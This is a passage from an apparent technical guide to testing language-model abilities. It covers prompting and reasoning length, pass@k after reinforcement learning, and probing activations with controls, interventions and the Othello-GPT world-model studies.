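A prompt that asks for written reasoning may bring out an ability by making the model attempt the problem properly or recall a relevant fact. It also lets the model do more computation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if it answers immediately, its first token depends on a chain of at most 96 layer steps. If it writes 200 tokens first, each one is fed back in at the first layer, and the answer can depend on a chain of 201 × 96 = 19,296 steps. The written text also stores intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

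In the earlier example of 347 × 689, a model that cannot produce the product directly may still be able to calculate 347 × 600 = 208,200, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 9 = 3,123, then add them to get 239,083. If it does, it satisfies the prompting claim for three-digit multiplication, provided the claim states how many tokens the model may write. The hardest multiplications and divisions in Kreitner and colleagues' tests took thousands of tokens.

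To help show what the written steps contribute, a tester can replace them with meaningless text of the same length. This text gives the model more tokens to compute on, but it contains no intermediate results and does not lengthen the chain of steps. If the score stays high, it did not depend on the content of the steps. The tester can also change one result in the steps, say from 27,760 to 28,760, and let the model continue. An answer that is exactly 1,000 too high shows that the model used the written figure.

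In the word-sense tests by Zhou and colleagues, asking for an explanation first had mixed effects. These are average scores over the six models, in per cent:

| Task | Answer only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense or not, broad senses | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| The same, with a list of senses | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Same sense or not, fine senses | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| The same, with a list of senses | 71.9 | 71.4 |
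| Choose the sense from a list, broad senses | 86.3 | 92.7 |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from the weaker models. The 7-billion-weight Mistral went from 68.8% to 89.2%, while the largest Llama gained less than half a percentage point. Choosing between a few broad senses doesn't take a long calculation, so the explanation probably helped Mistral more by letting it use what it had already learned than by supplying computation it lacked.

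Zhou and colleagues think explanations did not help with fine senses because they led the models to focus on small differences between the two sentences and treat these as differences in meaning. Longer reasoning can therefore lower a score by changing how a model interprets the question, so it makes sense to test with and without it.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the model writes several solutions to each training problem, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already produce occasionally.

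The argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries will fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds, is about 87%. A tester who samples once would probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

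*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics experiments mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

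An invented example with two problems shows how the scores can cross:

| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 55% |

The training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it has also made correct solutions to problem B so rare that 100 tries will probably all fail.

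Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. On a yes-or-no test like WiC, flipping a coin would give a pass@10 of 99.9%. Yue and colleagues' hardest mathematics problems came from the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would still reach 64% in 1,024 tries. They therefore read the written solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the original model did so for five of six, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The original models also overtook the trained ones in programming, and those results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

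Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied gave the models no fundamentally new reasoning and that the original model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. With enough tries, an original model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved. The original model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger reasoning model, beat its original at every number of tries (k), which suggests that it had learned something new.

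*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems before harder ones. The order is likely to matter because there is nothing to reward if every sampled solution to a problem fails, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with mathematics. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a harder one from almost nothing to a few per cent, and the training could then improve it further.

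It also isn't clear that raising a success rate differs in kind from adding an ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It completes the task on about 0.1% of tries, and 256 tries would include a success only 22% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the task on 60% of tries. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but only after training can it do the whole task in practice. The gain at large k is also useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

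A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given an astronomical number of tries, even randomly sampled tokens would produce a correct solution. A claim about what a model can or cannot do, if based on repeated sampling, therefore needs to state the number of tries, k.

There is good evidence that most of the gain was elicitation in the models and training runs studied. The evidence is weaker for the leading companies' models, which are larger and have had much more reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually enable a model to solve problems that the original can't. Testers with access to both versions can check by sampling the original many times on the problems that only the trained version seems to solve.

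### How much elicitation is enough

A tester can always try another prompt, allow longer reasoning, or train the model further. Google DeepMind stated in 2025 that there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough. A tester can at least report how much each stronger procedure raised the score. If the last few raised it very little, the conclusion that the model lacks the ability is more credible than if the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

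Much published research stops well short of that point. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model of a higher tier from the same company, is 7.9 points.

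The headline figure is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test dates for most papers, which don't state them. In the 746 papers with both a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful to test recent models, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures.

Missing information about elicitation is a clearer problem. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. Yet about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be unable to tell that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with a single prompt and no reasoning.

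Small losses from weak elicitation can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test, such as the choice of model, the prompt and the tools, each preserved 90% of the performance, only 39% would remain. This assumes that the losses are independent, which they admit is a simplification. Longer reasoning, for example, can partly make up for a poor prompt. They did not rerun any of the evaluations with better models or settings, so some of the failures in these papers may still occur even when both are improved.

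## Reading a property from activations with a probe

Most of the tests described so far rely on a model's outputs. Only someone who can run the model and record its activations can test the encoding claim, that the activations contain some piece of information. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Probes take little compute to train and often score above 90%, but a high score can have causes that have little to do with what the model has learned.

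### Building a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations show that the units digits in 48 + 76 carry, which means that they add up to 10 or more. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several thousand additions. Label each one 1 if the units digits carry and 0 if they don't.
2. Run the model on every addition without changing its weights, and save the activation at one token and one layer, such as the token "76" in layer 15.
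3. Fit a linear classifier to most of the saved activations and their labels.
4. Measure its accuracy or AUC on additions that it has not seen, preferably of a different kind.

The classifier computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the probe's probability that the digits carry. If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and fitting gave w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b would be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and p would be sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.73. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the correct labels probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The list w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. To predict a quantity such as a latitude, testers leave out the sigmoid and fit w·h + b to that quantity.

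A probe's score on its own training examples is almost no evidence that the activations encode the property. A model with 8 billion weights typically has activations of 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with one weight per number can usually fit even random labels for about 4,000 examples.

### Choosing the layer, token, classifier and test data

A property may become readable only after several layers and then become less readable in later ones, so testers usually train a probe for every layer. Reporting the layer with the best test score would inflate the result, just as reporting the best of several prompts does, so testers need separate data to choose the layer. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used cross-validation to rank layers when training probes on small models to predict the quality of written solutions. The labels were scores from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3,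 so the probes could show only that the small models encode how DeepSeek-V3 would score a solution.

The choice of token limits what a probe can find, because an activation in a left-to-right model contains nothing about later text. If all digits are equally common, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits carry, so always answering "no carry" is right 55% of the time. A probe at the token "48", which comes before the second number, can be right 75% of the time by guessing from the first number's units digit alone. For example, a first number that ends in 8 carries with eight of the ten possible second digits. A probe at "76" must therefore score above 75% to show that the activation contains information about both numbers. When a property belongs to a whole request, testers often use the activation at the last token of the prompt or average the activations of all its tokens.

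The classifier can be linear or a small neural network. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) explains that linear probes are usually used to test whether a property is directly accessible, while deeper probes can find information in a more complicated form. Suppose one direction shows whether the first number is odd and another shows whether the second is. No weighted sum of the two can show whether the total is odd, but a small network can compute it. The tester then wouldn't know whether the model had computed it too, which is the main argument for linear probes.

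If the training and test additions look alike, a probe may succeed by recognising particular digit pairs or a quirk of the template. Holding out whole groups makes a better test, for example training on 70 of the digit pairs and testing on the other 30, or training on bare sums and testing on stories about stamps. If the probe still succeeds, quirks of the training examples are unlikely to explain it. Failure is less informative, because the model may represent the same information differently in stories.

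### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, an earlier kind of network that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the context. Their probes predicted which of 45 parts of speech a word had. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

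selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, with selectivity in points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on random ones. Because it could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Cutthe network's hidden layer to 10 units, and selectivity improved with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units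 during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it didn't reliably help.

On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones. A simpler probe scored 89.0% on real labels and 82.4% on random ones. When Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the simpler probe scored 91.0% and the one with one hidden layer scored 90.5%. A probe with two hidden layers scored highest, at 92.8%, so ELMo may hold some information about sentence structure in a form that simple probes miss.

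A good control randomizes labels according to whatever the probe might exploit, which can be something other than the word, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

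Control tasks have also met objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task unlike the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt and scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points less than on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. An activation usually identifies its word, and the word determines the random tag.

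High selectivity can also mislead, because a probe can have it while computing the property itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But suppose an activation contains only the sizes of the two units digits, each along its own direction. A linear probe can add them and check whether the total exceeds 9.5, so it would detect every carry. It would do badly on random labels for the 100 digit pairs, so its selectivity would be high. The activation encodes the carry in the sense that a researcher can decode it, but the probe does the addition.

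### Baselines and measures of information

A probe may also pick up surface features of the text that have nothing to do with how the model works. The simplest check is to train the same kind of classifier on the text alone, for example on word counts. Another is to train the probe on activations from a network with random weights, since those activations still carry information about the input.

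Hewitt and Liang ran the second check by feeding ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network. With linear probes they got these results:

| Vectors | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The untrained network came within a percentage point of both trained layers, so most of the 97.2% doesn't depend on what ELMo learned about combining words. The table also shows why accuracy is a poor way to compare layers. The first layer scored slightly higher than the second, but its probe was less selective, possibly because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

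It would be wrong to conclude that ELMo's second layer adds only 0.3 points' worth of information to the untrained baseline, because the two might get different words right. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this by giving the probe the baseline and the activation together and measuring

added information = H(label | baseline) − H(label | baseline and activation)

H is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains after the best probe of a given type has made its prediction. A drop in H measures usable information, meaning what that type of probe can extract; a stronger type could extract more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe given only a word's identity leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty, and a probe given only the activation also leaves 0.40. If a probe given both leaves 0.15 bits, the activation adds 0.25 bits to what the word's identity provides. Subtracting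 the first two figures would miss this, because their difference is zero.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. If the probe learns the task from few examples, most of the labels take few bits. Perez and colleagues used the same principle to choose prompts.

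They applied this to the part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in kilobits, and sending the labels without any probe would take about 5,100:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

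In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still have the shorter code. Voita and Titov also found that code length varied less than accuracy when they changed the probe's size. But a short code does not show that the model computed the property. In the carry example, a linear probe would need few examples to learn to add two digits, so the code could be short even if the model had not computed the carry.

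### A probe checked against text-only baselines

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows what such baselines can reveal. The study asked whether a model's activations contain information about what a user's request requires. Its framework, TACIT, sorts requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether the request changes something in the world, such as making a booking. This gives eight classes, so random guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time.

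They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe for each property on 1,600 requests. A separate set of 160 requests determined the layer for each probe. The 920 test requests included some from subject areas and benchmarks that were absent from the training data. The text-only classifiers used the same training requests. One of them used vectors from E5, a network that summarises the meaning of a sentence. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right, in per cent:

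| Method | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| The same, with short letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |

On the main test, the probe gets 94%, but counting words and letter sequences gets 86% without any language model. Only the 8-point difference is evidence of anything that the wording doesn't readily provide. Without the last three rows of the table, the 94% would look like strong evidence that Llama works out what a request needs before it answers.

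The last column is more informative. Choo and colleagues collected 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that someone must look up an inventory, but the request already includes the number it asks for. On these requests, the probes beat the best text-only method by almost 22 points, and probes on three other models did about as well. The probes' score still fell by more than a third, so they too must depend partly on surface cues.

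Some of the remaining advantage could come from the probe recognising a benchmark's style, because certain classes in half of the training set came from particular benchmarks. In the other half, each scenario has one request for every class, which reduces this risk. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every stylistic shortcut and that they did not test whether the models use the information the probe reads when choosing a tool.

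They also report that the three probes' directions are almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.016, −0.009 and −0.030. They rightly do not treat this as proof that the properties are independent, since random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, with cosines typically about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 in size.

### Does Llama 2 contain a map of the world?

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, artworks and news events. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each name to predict the latitude and longitude or the date. The first two columns of the table give R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, for the 70-billion-weight model:

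| Names | R², linear probe | R², small network | Error, ordinary test | Error, group held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
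| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes clearly find information about location, and deeper probes hardly improve on linear ones. The names contain clues, since about a quarter of the places in the world dataset came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But the scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers. Every layer receives the same names, so the later layers must make the location easier to read than it is from the names alone. Larger models also scored higher, although the largest model's activations are twice as long as the smallest model's, so its probes have twice as many weights.

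None of this requires a map. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a model might only encode which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn each country's average latitude from its training labels and add up the right numbers. Suppose the centres of countries vary in latitude with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and places vary around their country's centre with one of 5. (These figures are invented.) Predicting the centre every time would give

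R² = 20² / (20² + 5²) ≈ 0.94

which is higher than the 0.911 in the table. In that case, the geography would be in the probe.

To test this explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country, state or borough out of the probe's training data for places, and a whole century, decade or year for dates. For each name tested, the error in the last two columns is the share of names whose predicted positions lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Random predictions would give 0.5. With a country held out, the error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to put the held-out country in the right direction on the map but at the wrong spot.

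They take this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. Broader categories could also explain the result. If the activations for Portuguese places share a "southern Europe" direction with those for Spanish ones, a probe trained without Portugal will still put it in roughly the right area. The evidence for dates is better, because holding out a century barely changed the error for historical figures. For New York, the probe did little better than chance on a held-out borough.

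Llama 2's activations therefore seem to contain approximate locations and dates for well-known names, in a form that a linear probe can read. The model may not use this information, however. When asked which of two cities is further north, it might rely on a memorized sentence that compares them instead of the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark state that a good probe score does not imply use. They also found single neurons with weights similar to the probes' directions, which is some evidence of use, but researchers have to change the activations to test it properly.

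### Lines, circles and spokes

Linear probes work so often that many researchers suspect a general rule, the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that every representation lies along a single line. The second is that an activation is the sum of a few such representations, out of a very large number of possible ones. If the first part were true, one direction would be enough to represent any concept.

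They found counterexamples in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week lie in order around a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day d sits at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

up to scale and rotation. No single line can hold this arrangement, because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and dog breeds into parts that never occur together, but a circle does not split in either way. Numbers provide another curved example. The model traced in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* arranges them along a helix.

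A circle still lies in a flat plane, so a linear probe with two outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine, can read the day. A linear probe with one output could fail even when every day can be read perfectly from that plane. For example, a straight line in the plane can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four.

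Having the circle also doesn't guarantee that a model can do arithmetic with days of the week. Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 right, compared with about 7 expected from guessing.

They also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B with controls. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model encodes the hour almost entirely in directions outside the plane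 of the circle.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were scattered widely and seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions. This removed the part of the activation that came from the preceding text and left seven separate clusters. When a sentence left two days possible, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

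The circle is real, but statistical regularities in the training text may explain it. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that such regularities can produce these layouts, and that a model can arrange a repeating concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

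## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A high probe score shows that an activation contains some information, but the later layers may ignore it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 5), and the later layers compute the margin between two answers by doubling the first number. A probe can read the second number perfectly, but changing that number leaves the margin at 6. Language models probably contain a lot of unused information like this, because traces of the input and of earlier steps can stay in the residual stream after the model has stopped using them.

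To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers change an activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can remove a direction from the activation, add a direction to it, or replace the activation with one from another input.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let v be a probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removal takes away the part of the activation that lies along it:

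h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose v marks whether the units digits of a sum carry. If the model with v removed gets 48 + 76 wrong but still gets 41 + 52 right, it needed v for the sum with a carry. The second sum helps rule out the possibility that the edit damaged the model more generally. A tester should also subtract random vectors of the same length as the part removed. Removing a random direction would be too weak a control, because an activation usually has very little along such a direction.

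Adding a direction, or steering, computes

h′ = h + a·v

where a sets the strength. If this makes the model answer 41 + 52 as though the digits carried, with 103, then adding v is sufficient to produce that error. A negative a should have the opposite effect on sums that do carry. A very large a will disrupt almost any output, so testers try several strengths and compare each with random vectors of equal size. Random vectors are an easy control to beat, so a tester should also try the direction for some unrelated property.

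A made-up example shows why it helps to try both removal and addition. An activation holds three numbers, all 4 when the digits carry and all −4 when they don't. The later layers use the larger of the first two numbers as the margin in favour of carrying and ignore the third.

| Change | Made to the first number | Made to the third number |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 when the digits carry | Margin stays at 4 | Margin stays at 4 |
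| Add 8 when the digits don't carry | Margin rises from −4 to 4 | Margin stays at −4 |

Suppose a model can use either of two numbers for the same purpose and doesn't use a third. Removing the first number has no more effect on the output than removing the third, because the second serves as a backup. Only adding to the first number shows that the model can use it. A removal that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a direction.

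The third method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. The prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that appears once. Munigety ran pairs of prompts that differed only in their names, copied part of the first run into the second, and measured

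recovery = (margin after patching − margin in the second run) / (margin in the first run − margin in the second run)

The margin is the logit of the first prompt's right answer minus the logit of the other name in that prompt. A recovery of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the first run's margin. Copying the output of one attention head in layer 9 at the last token gave a recovery of 1.02, so that output was enough to switch the answer.

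Patching copies everything that differs between the two runs, so the prompts must match closely. To test a probe's direction rather than the whole activation, a tester can copy only the part along v. As a control, the tester can copy from a prompt with the same answer, which should change nothing.

Munigety also tested removal, using directions found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of learned directions). Each direction responded mainly to one name. Removing one lowered the logits by about 0.7 in the way its name predicted, compared with an average margin of 3.73. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. These directions affect the answer but are not necessary for it, and a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect. The fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so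 the rest could contain backups.

The more selectively a direction responded to a name, the weaker its effect tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety reworded the prompts or used new names and objects, the effects shrank substantially, even where the directions still responded to the names as before. A direction that reliably detects a property can therefore be a poor way to control it. These results come from one small model and one task.

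### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of interventions to test a representation is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games and no ordinary text. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs then change colour. A person therefore has to know the colour of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

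Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move in a game from a list of the moves so far, without being given the board or the rules. Each move was a token naming one of 60 squares. The model has 8 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 512 numbers. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so the model can't just have memorised games.

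They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares when it read the model's best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. The model therefore seemed to encode the board, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't read accurately.

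To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed a single disc. They adjusted the activation at the last move by repeated small steps,

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They had to do this at every layer from the middle of the network onwards. When they edited one layer, the next could restore the disc's old colour, because its attention heads still brought in information from earlier moves.

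If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. If the model predicted two of three legal moves, the count would be 2, one for the illegal move it included and one for the legal move it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average count from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the right new set of moves, and the model can't have memorised moves for boards that never occur. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information to predict moves.

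Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for colours. Because the players alternate, "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To get the colour, a probe would have to combine "mine" with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that. A failed linear probe may therefore only mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

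The new directions also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, and the average count fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the step-by-step method. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average count fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### One board model or many local rules?

Nanda and colleagues found that the usual two-step account of Othello-GPT does not describe every prediction. In that account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later summarised, the model works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. From about move 30, however, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. Edits to the board information still worked late in the game, with an average error count of 0.11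 compared with 1.99 without an edit. So this information can still change the model's predictions, but the model may not need all of it. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule, such as checking what surrounds an empty square, may be enough.

A broader objection is that Othello-GPT works out the board with a large collection of local rules. One neuron, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies only to those squares, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong. Other neurons recognise patterns that make one particular move legal. Researchers who examined these neurons in 2024 thought a collection of such rules was the best explanation, although they couldn't rule out that the model also uses a more general method.

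This objection concerns how the model computes the board, and the edits show that it uses the result either way. Local rules may also be the best this kind of network can do. A person updates the board after every move, but as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers to do that for a full game, and Othello-GPT has 8. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. It shows that the encoding is not limited to one network, but local rules could produce it too.

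The dispute is partly about what "world model" should mean. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test based only on outputs. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not the other (distinction). Checking whether single moves are legal is not enough. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and any column with space is legal. A model that picks columns at random, without representing the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of states.

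They applied the test to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all of the models' next turns were legal. The last column gives the share of journeys that stayed valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones:

| Training routes | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
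| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Compression is a precision score and distinction is a recall score, and 1 is perfect for both. The first two models did very badly, although a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The random routes were also the largest training set, but the second model had about ten times as many routes as the first and did no better, so the variety of routes probably matters more than the number.

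The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests and handled unexpected moves almost perfectly. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games failed, even though both models did well on the usual tests. The critics' test therefore supports the claim that the first model tracks the board.

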